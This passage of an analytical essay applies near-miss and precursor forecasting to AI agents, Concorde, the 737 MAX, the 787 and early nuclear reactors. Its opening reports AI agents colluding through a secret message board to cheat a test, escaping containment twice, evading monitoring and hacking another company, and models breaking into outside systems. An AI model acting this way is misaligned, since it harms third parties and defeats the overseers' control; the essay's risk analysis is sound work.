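By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during security tests.

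Which of these count as precursors depends on the catastrophe. One possible catastrophe is a loss of control, in which agents escape from their developer, resist being shut down and do enormous harm. OpenAI's agents got part of the way. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test set up a secret message board to help each other cheat. They used it through May and June, then broke out onto the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the system, but two days later the agents broke out again undetected. OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. The shutdown worked once staff ordered it, but containment had failed twice and monitoring had failed for weeks, so the episode would easily meet the reactor programme's test for a precursor.

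Anthropic's four break-ins are weaker precursors of a loss of control. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they were doing. The break-ins are better precursors of a catastrophe in which an agent disables a hospital network or a power grid while believing it is part of an exercise. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

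Other cases are doubtful. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI's agents used ten more websites as message boards, and describes the activity as more like spam than hacking. Posts on ten websites by agents from one test should count as one precursor, not ten, unless the investigation finds separate causes.

The conditional probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. Reactor analysts could estimate the failure rate of backup pumps from thousands of demands on them, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to shut down escaped AI agents. The barriers are also unlikely to fail independently, because an agent that is good at avoiding a monitor is probably good at avoiding shutdown. The last step depends on what the agents would have done with more time, and agents trying to cheat on a test may not have done much.

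Suppose two analysts score the chance that each event would have ended in a catastrophe of either kind. The numbers are invented.

| Event | Worried analyst | Relaxed analyst |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's escape | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each of Anthropic's four break-ins | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Sum | 0.009 | 0.000014 |

If all five events came from one year of use, the estimates are 0.9% and 0.0014% a year, more than 600 times apart. Large disagreements have a precedent, since two teams of engineers differed by a factor of 100 over a single fire.

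An analyst can also add the sum to the shape of a gamma prior, as if that fraction of a catastrophe had happened. This is rough, but it shows when near misses matter. With a shape of 0.1, the worried analyst's sum of 0.009 raises the estimated rate by 9%, and the relaxed analyst's sum barely changes it. An event that scored 0.39, as Browns Ferry did, would multiply the rate by almost five.

### A warning or a proof of safety

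People can treat the same near miss as a warning or as proof that the defences work. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft to save time. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the craft was lost, and in a third a design flaw caused a problem but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the loss.

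*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes another experiment, in which participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Three-quarters of those who heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on, compared with only 13% of the others. Both groups knew that the risk was 40%, so the earlier escapes changed how participants felt about the risk, not their estimate of it.

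Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risk after a near miss presented as a disaster that had not happened, and less after one presented as a disaster that had almost happened.

NASA made the same mistake before *Challenger*. Feynman reported that hot gas had eroded the booster seals on earlier flights. He said officials took comfort because the erosion had gone only a third of the way through, which they called a safety factor of three, even though the design allowed for no erosion. Concorde similarly had a long history of burst tyres before one led to its fatal crash.

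However, a near miss can sometimes justify reassurance. It is evidence that precursors happen, but also that the remaining barrier works. Suppose the prior for the precursor rate has shape parameter a, and the prior for barrier failure carries the weight of k trials. Compared with the same record without the near miss, one precursor that the barrier stops multiplies the estimated precursor rate by (a + 1)/a and the estimated chance of barrier failure by k/(k + 1). The estimated catastrophe rate therefore rises if a is smaller than k and falls if a is larger.

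The estimate almost doubles if the forecaster hardly expected the precursor (a = 1) and already knew the barrier well (k = 100). It falls by 27% if the forecaster expected precursors (a = 10) and the barrier was nearly untested (k = 2).

A near miss is evidence that a barrier works only if the barrier stopped the accident. An accident avoided because of the position of the sun, for example, is not evidence that a safety system works. OpenAI staff shut the agents down, which is one successful trial of shutdown. But they did so only after the agents had attacked another company, so the episode is no evidence that monitoring would catch the next escape in time. The fact that the agents attacked an AI company rather than a hospital should not count as a defence either.

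### How disclosure rules change the count

A precursor count depends on what organisations have to report. Reporting by American reactors is close to ideal. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the law requires the reports, NRC inspectors work at every plant, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Even so, rule changes affected the counts. From 1984, plants had to file a detailed report of every event involving an emergency shutdown. The 1987 analysis found 63 precursors but kept only 33 in the main list, after setting a minimum conditional probability of one in a million. Because the screening and the models kept changing, Sattison advises against using the reports to judge overall risk trends.

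AI developers have much more discretion over which incidents they disclose and when. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI had released details only of the attack on Hugging Face. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of which had happened months earlier. A forecaster who plotted these cases by publication date would see a sudden rise in the autumn.

OpenAI also withheld an incident in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. The company said the incident resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That may be a sensible reason not to issue another press release, but a precursor analysis has to count repeated incidents. The head of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not have covered these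 events. OpenAI was writing a voluntary reporting framework at the time.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation group METR, sorts incidents into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them. These tiers are a useful substitute for conditional probabilities that nobody can defend. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

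Forecasters can use incidents found by outsiders to estimate how many the developer left unpublished. If independent investigators find ten incidents and the developer had already published four of them, its list probably contains about 40% of the total, so the forecaster can multiply the published count by 2.5 to estimate the total. This assumes that publication and outside discovery are unrelated. If conspicuous incidents are more likely to be both published and found by outsiders, the true total is higher than this estimate.

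Complete reporting would also make a clean record stronger evidence of safety. The reactor programme found 169 precursors for one severe accident. If AI systems had the same ratio, and the base rate implied 0.02 catastrophes over the record so far, the forecaster would expect 3.4 precursors. A record without a catastrophe would have a 98% chance, so it would be almost no evidence of safety. It would be much stronger evidence if the record also had no precursors, since the chance of that would be only 3%. But the record would also show no precursors if a developer didn't report them.

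## Test on small-fleet airliners

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Air France and British Airways flew from 1976, had 14 aircraft in service and went 24 years without a death. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of titanium that had fallen off another airliner five minutes earlier. The strip cut a tyre, debris from the tyre caused a fuel tank to rupture, and the fuel caught fire. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000* lists 109 deaths on board and four on the ground.

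Within days of the crash, the journalist Don Phillips pointed out that it had turned Concorde from statistically the safest airliner into the most dangerous one still flying. His article, which SeoulMan (2000) reposted on a travel forum in *Aircraft Safety Statistics*, gave Concorde's rate of hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) as zero before the crash and 11.64 per million flights after it. *Statistics*, a table from the website AirDisaster.Com, later gave 12.5 fatal accidents per million flights and ranked Concorde last.

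The rate of 12.5 accidents per million flights comes from dividing one accident by a rounded 80,000 flights. BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse* (2022) gives the count as 83,941, which makes the rate 11.9. Either way the record was tiny, and Phillips noted that the world's Boeing 737s flew more hours in a week than the Concordes had ever flown. Learmount (2001), reviewing the year's accidents for Flight International, remarked that a good record is a judgement of past performance and doesn't guarantee the future.

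### Before and after 25 July 2000

A forecaster just before the crash would have needed a base rate. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) lists 661 hull losses and 487 fatal accidents in 378.6 million departures of Western-built jets from 1959 to 2000, or 1.75 and 1.29 per million departures. A round figure between the two is 1.5 per million.

At that rate, the expected number of accidents in Concorde's whole career was 0.13, and the chance of a clean record was 88%. The 24 years were therefore almost no evidence that Concorde was safer than an average jet. Here is what each method gives, in accidents per million flights:

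| Method | Just before the crash | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents divided by flights | 0 | 11.9 |
| Rule of succession | 11.9 | 23.8 |
| 1,082-claim credibility rule, base rate 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Base rate 1.5, shape 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Base rate 1.5, shape 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Base rate 1.5, shape 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.3 |

Before the July 2000 crash, the rule of succession gave the same figure that newspapers reported afterward, because the rule adds one imaginary accident to the record. Anyone who relied on it would have been less surprised by the crash. But the rule would have given a similarly high estimate for any aircraft type with few flights, and most of those estimates would have been false alarms.

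The credibility rule's estimate barely changes in either direction, its usual fault with rare events. The gamma priors give more sensible estimates, which are within a factor of two of each other before the crash and nearly a factor of three apart after it. The result of the worst-case method from software safety barely changes with the clean record either. An assessor who began 50% sure that Concorde was a hundred times safer than the average jet could have claimed after those flights only 53% confidence that it was at least as safe as the average.

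The choice of reference class mattered more than any of this. In Boeing's figures for 1991 to 2000, scheduled passenger flights had 0.71 hull losses or fatal accidents per million departures, and all other flights, including charters and cargo, had 5.82. The Concorde that crashed was flying a charter, although the type mostly flew scheduled services. Early jets that had left commercial service by 2000, such as the Comet, the Caravelle and the Trident, had lost 14.39 aircraft per million departures. With a shape of 1, a forecaster would have estimated Concorde's rate before the crash at 0.7 per million using scheduled flights as the reference class, and at 6.5 using those early jets. These estimates differ by a factor of about ten, whereas 24 clean years lowered the estimate by only 11% when the base rate was 1.5.

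One accident doesn't justify much confidence about the accident rate either. The usual 95% confidence interval for one accident in 83,941 flights runs from 0.3 to 66 accidents per million flights.

### Fifty-seven burst or deflated tyres

Counting precursors made Concorde's record look much less clean. BEA found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, 22 of them during takeoff. Twelve of the 57 damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and six of those punctured a tank. Concorde had about one tyre failure per 1,500 flights, against about one per 100,000 for the Airbus A340, though BEA thinks the A340's true rate is probably higher because airlines don't report every case.

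The worst incident happened at Washington on 14 June 1979. One tyre deflated on takeoff and another burst, and pieces of wheel and tyre punctured three fuel tanks. Fuel leaked at 4 kilograms a second, and the aircraft lost one hydraulic system and part of another. The crew landed safely 24 minutes later.

Six punctures in 83,941 flights is a rate of 71 per million. None had caused a fire, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of a fire at the next puncture at 1 in 8. If any such fire would destroy the aircraft, the estimated accident rate is 8.9 per million. The same calculation for all 57 tyre failures, with a 1 in 59 chance that the next one causes a fire, gives 11.5 per million.

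Both figures are close to the 11.9 that the rule of succession gave without counting precursors. With k precursors over T flights and no catastrophe, the estimate is k/T × 1/(k + 2), which approaches 1/T as k grows. Counting precursors therefore improves on the clean record only if the forecaster has other evidence about how often a precursor leads to catastrophe.

After the Washington incident, the manufacturer, Aérospatiale, concluded that tyre bursts were more likely and more harmful than the certification had assumed, but that the risk of fire was limited. Its engineers reasoned that the holes were small, the fuel leaked slowly, and most of it would stream away behind the wing without meeting anything hot enough to light it. After tests in 1980, they decided that the underside of the wing needed no protection. If an analyst had translated "limited" into a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster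 per puncture, the estimate would have been 0.07 per million, a twentieth of an average jet's total accident rate.

In July 2000 the tank failed in a way nobody had seen on a civil aircraft. The most likely explanation is that a heavy piece of tyre hit the wing and displaced the fuel inside with enough force to burst a panel outwards some distance from the impact. The leak was far larger than the study had considered. The defensible precursor estimates therefore ran from 0.07 to about 9 per million, which is too wide a range for a forecast.

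The trend would also have misled an analyst. Airlines fitted stronger wheels and tyres in 1982 and changed brake maintenance in the mid-1990s, and tyre failures on takeoff fell from one per 1,850 flights before 1982 to one in 17,261 flights from 1995 to 2000. No tank had been punctured since 1993. A forecaster who gave more weight to recent years would have estimated the lowest risk just before the crash. The changes had dealt with the causes of earlier bursts, but foreign objects on runways still cut tyres, and the wing was as thin as before.

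Even so, the precursors pointed to the right part of the aircraft, which is what Minogue thought such analyses did best for reactors. Concorde had nearly seventy times the A340's rate of tyre failures and fuel tanks above its wheels, so this weakness was visible without an accident rate. After the crash, Learmount reports, French and British investigators wanted Concorde's airworthiness certificates suspended until someone had dealt with the tyre risk. They called blow-outs "not an improbable event on Concorde", a description the record already supported in 1981.

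### The types that were clean in 2000

People remember Concorde for its crash, so any method that estimated a high risk for it beforehand looks good. A fairer test follows every airliner type that had a clean safety record on a given date.

Phillips's article names five other types that had no hull losses in July 2000: the Airbus A330 and A340, and the Boeing 777, 717 and 737NG (the 737 generation before the MAX). By the end of 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the 737NG had 23 hull losses, 11 of them fatal. The A330 had six and the 777 had four, with two fatal for each type. The A340 had two, neither fatal, and the 717 still had none.

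To compare forecasts with results, a forecaster also needs the number of flights. BEA gives the totals for the month of the Concorde crash, 417,000 for the A330 and 439,000 for the A340. Boeing's accident rates imply that the A330 then flew about 16.3 million more flights by the end of 2025, and the A340 about 3.1 million. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 makes a useful third case because it had a small fleet and a bad record, with five hull losses in about 960,000 flights by the end of 2000. It flew about 2.3 million more. This table shows how many later hull losses each method would have predicted in 2000, given the number of flights that followed:

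| Method | A330 | A340 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull losses divided by flights | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Rule of succession | 39 | 7.1 | 14 |
| Base rate 1.75, ignoring the type's own record | 28 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Base rate 1.75, shape 1 | 16 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| Base rate 1.75, shape 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 11 |
| Base rate 0.71, shape 1 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| **What happened** | **6** | **2** | **6** |

The rule of succession predicted more than six times the actual number of A330 losses. The all-time base rate of 1.75 was also too high, mainly because flying became safer. From 2001 to 2025, airlines lost about 0.6 jets per million departures. No method in the table allows for that improvement, and a forecaster in 2000 could have done so only by choosing a more recent or narrower reference class.

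The last forecast in the table does so by starting from the rate for scheduled passenger flights in the 1990s, and it comes closest overall. That is encouraging, but three types are limited evidence, and it is easier to prefer 0.71 after seeing the results. Choosing that rate in advance was reasonable for the A330 and A340, which mostly carry passengers on scheduled flights. It was harder to defend for the MD-11, since several of those that crashed were carrying cargo. A forecaster who had used Boeing's 5.82 for charter, cargo and other flights would have predicted 12 MD-11 losses, twice the actual number.

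Clean records did little to improve these forecasts. With a starting base rate of 0.71, the A330's 417,000 clean flights lowered its predicted losses from 11.5 to 8.9. The MD-11's five losses raised its prediction from 1.6 to 5.7, which was almost exactly right. The MD-11's record changed its forecast more because five accidents are far more than expected at that base rate, while no accidents in 417,000 flights is about what the rate predicts.

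Base rates for newer types also depend on their generation. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* groups jets by cockpit technology and gives a ten-year average for each group. For the two oldest generations, the figures are from the last years in which they flew more than a million flights.

| Generation | Examples | Hull losses per million flights | Fatal accidents per million flights |
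|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707 | 4.48 | 2.45 |
| Second, from 1964 | Concorde, Boeing 727 | 3.24 | 1.11 |
| Third, from 1980 | MD-11, 737NG, 737 MAX | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | A330, 777, 787 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Airbus has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. Newer jets have also flown in years with better training and air traffic control. But a forecaster who used the all-time average for a new jet today would start with an estimate about ten times too high.

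Small fleets still produce misleading hull-loss rates. In Boeing's latest table, the A350 has 0.46 hull losses per million departures and the A320neo family has 0.04, although each has lost one aircraft.

### Five months with the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, about a year and a half after regulators certified the type. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that pushes the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia for much the same reason, killing 157 people.

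On 3 December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated how many crashes to expect if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even after its emergency directive to pilots, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The committee calculated that this meant one crash every two years for 30 years. Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would mean one every three years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

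The FAA's lifetime total of 15 crashes was for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. In the five months between the crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 to 387 aircraft and flew only about 130 aircraft-years, so the FAA's estimate implied a 1.3% chance of a second crash in that time.

Other starting points, using two rough inputs, give very different answers. If the fleet grew steadily after certification, it had flown about 190 aircraft-years when the first aircraft crashed. The 737NG's rate of 0.16 hull losses per million flights is about one per 6,250 aircraft-years, since each airliner makes about 1,000 flights a year.

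| Basis for the forecast | Chance of a second crash in the five months |
|---|---|
| FAA estimate | 1.3% |
| 737NG rate, shape 1, updated on the first crash | 4% |
| 737NG rate, shape 0.1, updated on the first crash | 15% |
| FAA estimate, but with half of all crews failing to recover | 49% |
| Rule of succession, updated on the first crash | 65% |

The second crash is evidence for the forecasts lower in the table, though a single event can't choose between 15% and 65%.

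Much of the FAA's low figure came from an assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS activated by mistake. Precursor analysts have to supply conditional probabilities of this kind, and there was already evidence against this one. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, so one of the two crews that had faced the fault in service had lost the aircraft. Laplace's rule gives a 50% failure rate from those two cases. Even a forecaster who gave the FAA's 1% as much weight as ten earlier trials would have raised it to about 9%.

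The FAA's safety chief described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off" in February 2019. In terms of the gamma prior, he was treating the rate as so well known that one accident couldn't change it. The FAA said it had used the estimate to validate its directive to pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The agency grounded the MAX only after the second crash and a second assessment. The National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's risk method and made 13 recommendations, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. The Academy found that the staff who used the method had too little training and expertise.

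### The 787's first fatal accident

The Boeing 787, by contrast, had a long clean record before one crashed shortly after takeoff in June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing's summary lists the type among those with more than a million departures, at least twelve times Concorde's total.

But accidents had also become much rarer. The fourth generation averaged 0.10 hull losses per million flights, so the expected number in a million flights was slightly lower than the 0.13 for Concorde's entire career. If the 787 had made five million flights, it would still have had a 61% chance of a clean record at that rate. With a shape of 1, the estimate would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.07 per million before the crash and risen to 0.13 after it. With a shape of 0.1, it would have fallen to 0.02 and then risen to 0.18.

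In 1965, a million clean flights would have been strong evidence that a jet was safer than its rivals, but in 2025 that is roughly what everyone expects of a jet.

The 787's record can also look clean because of how manufacturers count accidents. Boeing's April 2026 table still lists zero hull losses for the 787, and Airbus also leaves the 2025 crash out of its statistics. Both companies exclude an accident until investigators have classified its cause, and this crash was still unclassified when they published. A forecaster who copied the 787's rate from either source would have started from a clean record despite the crash.

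## Test on early nuclear power

Nuclear engineers in the 1950s and 1960s had no record comparable to the hundreds of millions of earlier flights that forecasters of airliner accidents can use. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how widely their estimates varied. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. In the mid-1960s it obtained two more estimates but published neither. One came from a contractor with very little operating data, who concluded only that major accidents were no more frequent than one per 500 years of operation, a loose upper limit of the kind a short clean record allows. The other combined judgement with failure data and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion.

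In 1972 the AEC tried again with the Reactor Safety Study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led nearly 60 experts for three years. They built the first full plant model using fault trees, diagrams of how failures of small parts can combine to make a whole system fail. Their median estimate was 0.5 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. The mean was 0.9 per 10,000, because their range of possible rates had a long upper end.

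According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, critics attacked these figures, and the review committee under Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". About two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Commission announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimates of overall risk (quoted in Raju).

On 26 February 1979 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the study. Rasmussen defended it and cited a supporting Bayesian analysis by Apostolakis and Mosleh. The analysis took account of the Browns Ferry fire, the views of the study's critics and 310 reactor-years of American operation without a core melt. In *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979), given the same day, the NRC's chairman reported about 440 reactor-years without an accident that had significantly affected public health, so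 the 310 was probably an older count.

Thirty days later, on 28 March, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. On 24 May the same subcommittee held its second day of hearings about the accident.

### A fire counted as 0.03 of a melt

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, built their prior from the operating record and then treated the Reactor Safety Study as new evidence, like the opinion of an expert whose reliability is in doubt. Most of what follows comes from Robert Easterling of Sandia National Laboratories, who criticized their numbers in detail in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1980).

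They based their prior on the 310 reactor-years. No core had melted, but they counted the serious fire at Browns Ferry as 0.03 of a melt, which gives a rate of about 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. They wanted the prior to have that mean and only a 1% chance that the rate was above 150 per 10,000, the 99% upper limit from 310 reactor-years without a melt. They chose a gamma prior with a shape of 0.12 and a prior exposure of 120 reactor-years. It met the second condition, but its mean was 10 per 10,000, ten times their target. They thought the prior was cautious because the error was on the high side.

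Apostolakis and Mosleh next turned to the study, where the most likely rate on the curve was 0.15 melts per 10,000 reactor-years. After considering the critics, they judged that this was most likely too low by a factor of ten, so they used a likelihood that peaked at 1.5 per 10,000. It has the same form as the likelihood of a record with one melt in 6,667 reactor-years.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

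rate^(−0.88) × exp(−120 × rate) × rate × exp(−6,667 × rate) = rate^0.12 × exp(−6,787 × rate),

a gamma curve with a shape of 1.12 and an exposure of 6,787 reactor-years. Its peak is at 0.18 per 10,000, almost back at the study's 0.15.

Easterling found this hard to believe, because Apostolakis and Mosleh had started from a fairly firm judgement that the study was wrong by a factor of ten, and 0.03 of a melt in 310 reactor-years had nearly cancelled it. The trouble was the first factor in the formula, rate^(−0.88). A record with x melts multiplies the curve by rate^x, so this factor acts like a record of minus 0.88 melts. Added to the one melt in the likelihood, it leaves only 0.12 of a melt.

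Every gamma prior with a shape below 1 has a negative count (minus 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior), so a negative count isn't a mistake in itself. It does show how much of the probability lies close to zero. In a table by Martz, half of the prior is on rates below 0.16 melts per 10,000 reactor-years, and 5% is on rates below one in 13 trillion. A record of 310 reactor-years can't support either figure.

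The peak overstates the damage to the estimate, because the peak of a lopsided curve can move much farther than its mean. With a uniform prior and without the 310 reactor-years, the study and its critics imply a mean of 3.0 per 10,000. Adding the record in the ordinary way, as a factor of exp(−310 × rate), lowers that mean by about 4%. Apostolakis and Mosleh's prior lowered it by 45%, to 1.7. That would ordinarily take about 5,450 clean reactor-years, so in effect they gave the record nearly eighteen times its real weight.

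### The letters

Martz, a statistician at Los Alamos, wrote to the journal in August 1979 to object that Apostolakis and Mosleh had put observations in the prior and opinion in the likelihood. Statisticians normally do the opposite. He also noted that their version of the critics' opinion carried far more weight than the operating record, and he thought the record should carry more.

Apostolakis and Mosleh answered that Bayes' rule works with any kind of evidence, and that for events as rare as core melts the new evidence will nearly always be expert opinion. They wrote that Martz's preferred order was common practice, but "It is improper to call it proper." They were right about the mathematics, since multiplying two curves gives the same result in either order. But Martz was right to be suspicious, because to use the record as a prior, they had to replace it with a curve fitted to a mean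 and an upper limit. That curve contained information about very low rates that the record didn't.

Martz's recalculation was also wrong. He split the original likelihood into two parts, one of them for a clean record of 6,000 reactor-years, but their product doesn't equal the original. He got a mean of 1.5 per 10,000, lower than the one he was criticising, and later published a correction.

Easterling pooled the two sets of pseudo-data directly, which gives 1.03 melts in 6,977 reactor-years. In their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh agreed that their prior had been "strong on the low side" and listed the results together. The table gives these results as melts per 10,000 reactor-years, with the study's own figures from Martz's table.

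| | Peak | Median | Mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Apostolakis and Mosleh, as published | 0.18 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

They did not consider the changes very significant for risk analysis, apart from the one in the peak. That is fair, because a factor of 1.7 in the mean is small compared with the uncertainty about the factor of ten. They also said they might have avoided the criticism by publishing several posteriors based on different assumptions.

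The corrected mean also depends on how the pseudo-data are turned into a prior. Easterling's 1.03 melts are added to a uniform prior, which counts as one more melt, so the corrected curve has a shape of 2.03. If "one melt in 6,667 reactor-years" is instead read as a gamma prior with a shape of 1, following Waller and Martz's definition of pseudo-data, the mean after the clean record is 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years. Forecasters who publish pseudo-data should therefore give both the shape and the exposure, since a phrase like "one in 6,667" can mean two rates that differ by a factor of two.

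Easterling also objected to Rasmussen's use of the analysis in Congress. Apostolakis and Mosleh replied that Rasmussen had quoted only their upper limit, which the correction barely changed, and had warned that others might judge differently. But the analysis could not have independently supported the study, because 6,667 of its 6,787 reactor-years of exposure came from the study's own estimate, adjusted for the critics.

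### Scoring the 1979 forecasts

Suppose several forecasters had used these methods on the day of the hearing, based on the record of 310 reactor-years. A uniform prior on the rate gives t/(T + t), the formula from the section on the rule of succession. The US had logged 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, according to Rose and Sweeting's chapter *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, so about 3,290 came after Hendrie's count of 440.

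| Forecast | Mean rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance of a melt in the next 100 reactor-years | Melts expected in the next 3,290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 32 | 24% | 10.6 |
| Jeffreys prior | 16 | 13% | 5.3 |
| Corrected analysis | 2.9 | 2.8% | 0.96 |
| Published analysis | 1.7 | 1.6% | 0.54 |
| Reactor Safety Study, mean | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.30 |
| Reactor Safety Study, median | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.16 |
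| **What happened** | | **one melt** | **1** |

Anyone comparing the forecasts in 1980 would have chosen the uniform prior, which had put the chance of a melt in the next 100 reactor-years at 24%. That was nearly nine times the chance from the corrected analysis and about fifty times the chance from the study's median. By 2011 the corrected analysis was the more accurate of the two, having predicted 0.96 melts when there had been one, while the uniform prior had predicted almost eleven.

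Even so, one melt in 3,290 reactor-years doesn't distinguish the methods very well. The chance of exactly one melt was 30% under the corrected analysis, 23% under the published one, 14% under the study's median and 8% under the uniform prior. The best method therefore gave this outcome less than four times the probability the worst did. Using Hendrie's 440 reactor-years instead of 310 would have lowered the uniform prior's first forecast from 24% to 19% and left the corrected analysis's at 2.8%.

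The conclusion that the corrected analysis did best should be treated with caution, for two reasons. First, the reactors changed after the accident, as Apostolakis later stressed, so the rate in 1979 may have been higher than the record since then suggests. Second, the analysis did well mainly because of the factor of ten, which was a judgement about how much weight the critics deserved. If Apostolakis and Mosleh had trusted the study, their answer would have been several times too low, and 310 clean reactor-years would not have corrected it.

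It is also uncertain whether there was one melt. Under Lewis's definition, "core on the floor", the record was still clean in 2011, and the study's median looks best of all. The starting point mattered much less by 2011 than it had in 1979. With one melt added to the record, the uniform prior gives 5.6 per 10,000, the Jeffreys prior 4.2, the corrected analysis 3.0 and the published one 2.1. The highest of these four estimates was about twenty times the lowest in 1979, but less than three times the lowest in 2011.

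The accident at Three Mile Island improved the study's reputation. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important routes to a meltdown, and the NRC's historian notes that both played a part in the accident. Udall (1979), however, reported in *Oversight Hearings on Three Mile Island* that the subcommittee's task force blamed design defects more than the operators.

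### Melts that the record left out

All of these forecasts started from a record that was clean only for American commercial light-water reactors. Other kinds of reactor had already melted fuel, some of them in the US. The table shows three published lists. The nuclear analyst Thomas Cochran compiled the first, which appears in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents*.

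| Year | Reactor | Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | Raju | Rose and Sweeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Sodium Reactor Experiment, California | 1 | – | – |
| 1961 | SL-1, Idaho | 1 | – | – |
| 1966 | Enrico Fermi 1, Michigan | 1 | – | – |
| 1967 | Chapelcross 2, Scotland | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1969 | Saint-Laurent A1, France | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island 2, Pennsylvania | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1980 | Saint-Laurent A2, France | 1 | 1 | – |
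| 1986 | Chernobyl 4, Ukraine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1989 | Greifswald 5, East Germany | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2011 | Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3, Japan | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **10** | **8** | **4** |
| | **Rate per 10,000 reactor-years** | **6.7** | **5.2** | **2.7** |

The three lists agree on only three accidents. Raju leaves out experimental plants and counts only accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel, including the one at Saint-Laurent in 1969, which melted 50 kilograms. Rose and Sweeting worked from a list in the *Guardian* and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, neither of which includes the Saint-Laurent accidents. In contrast, *Nuclear accidents and developments in nuclear safety and radiation protection* (2023), by the French nuclear regulator ASN, lists those accidents among five milestone events, along with Chernobyl and Fukushima.

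A forecaster in February 1979 could therefore have counted five melts, three of them in the US. Using them to forecast melts at American utilities' reactors assumes that the reactors were similar enough to share a melt rate. But the Californian reactor was cooled by sodium, the Michigan one was a breeder cooled by liquid metal, and the Scottish and French ones used gas and graphite. Three American melts in 440 reactor-years would be a rate of 68 per 10,000 reactor-years, which predicts 22 more by 2011. Forecasters who left these melts out were therefore mostly right, and counting them at full weight would have made their forecasts much worse.

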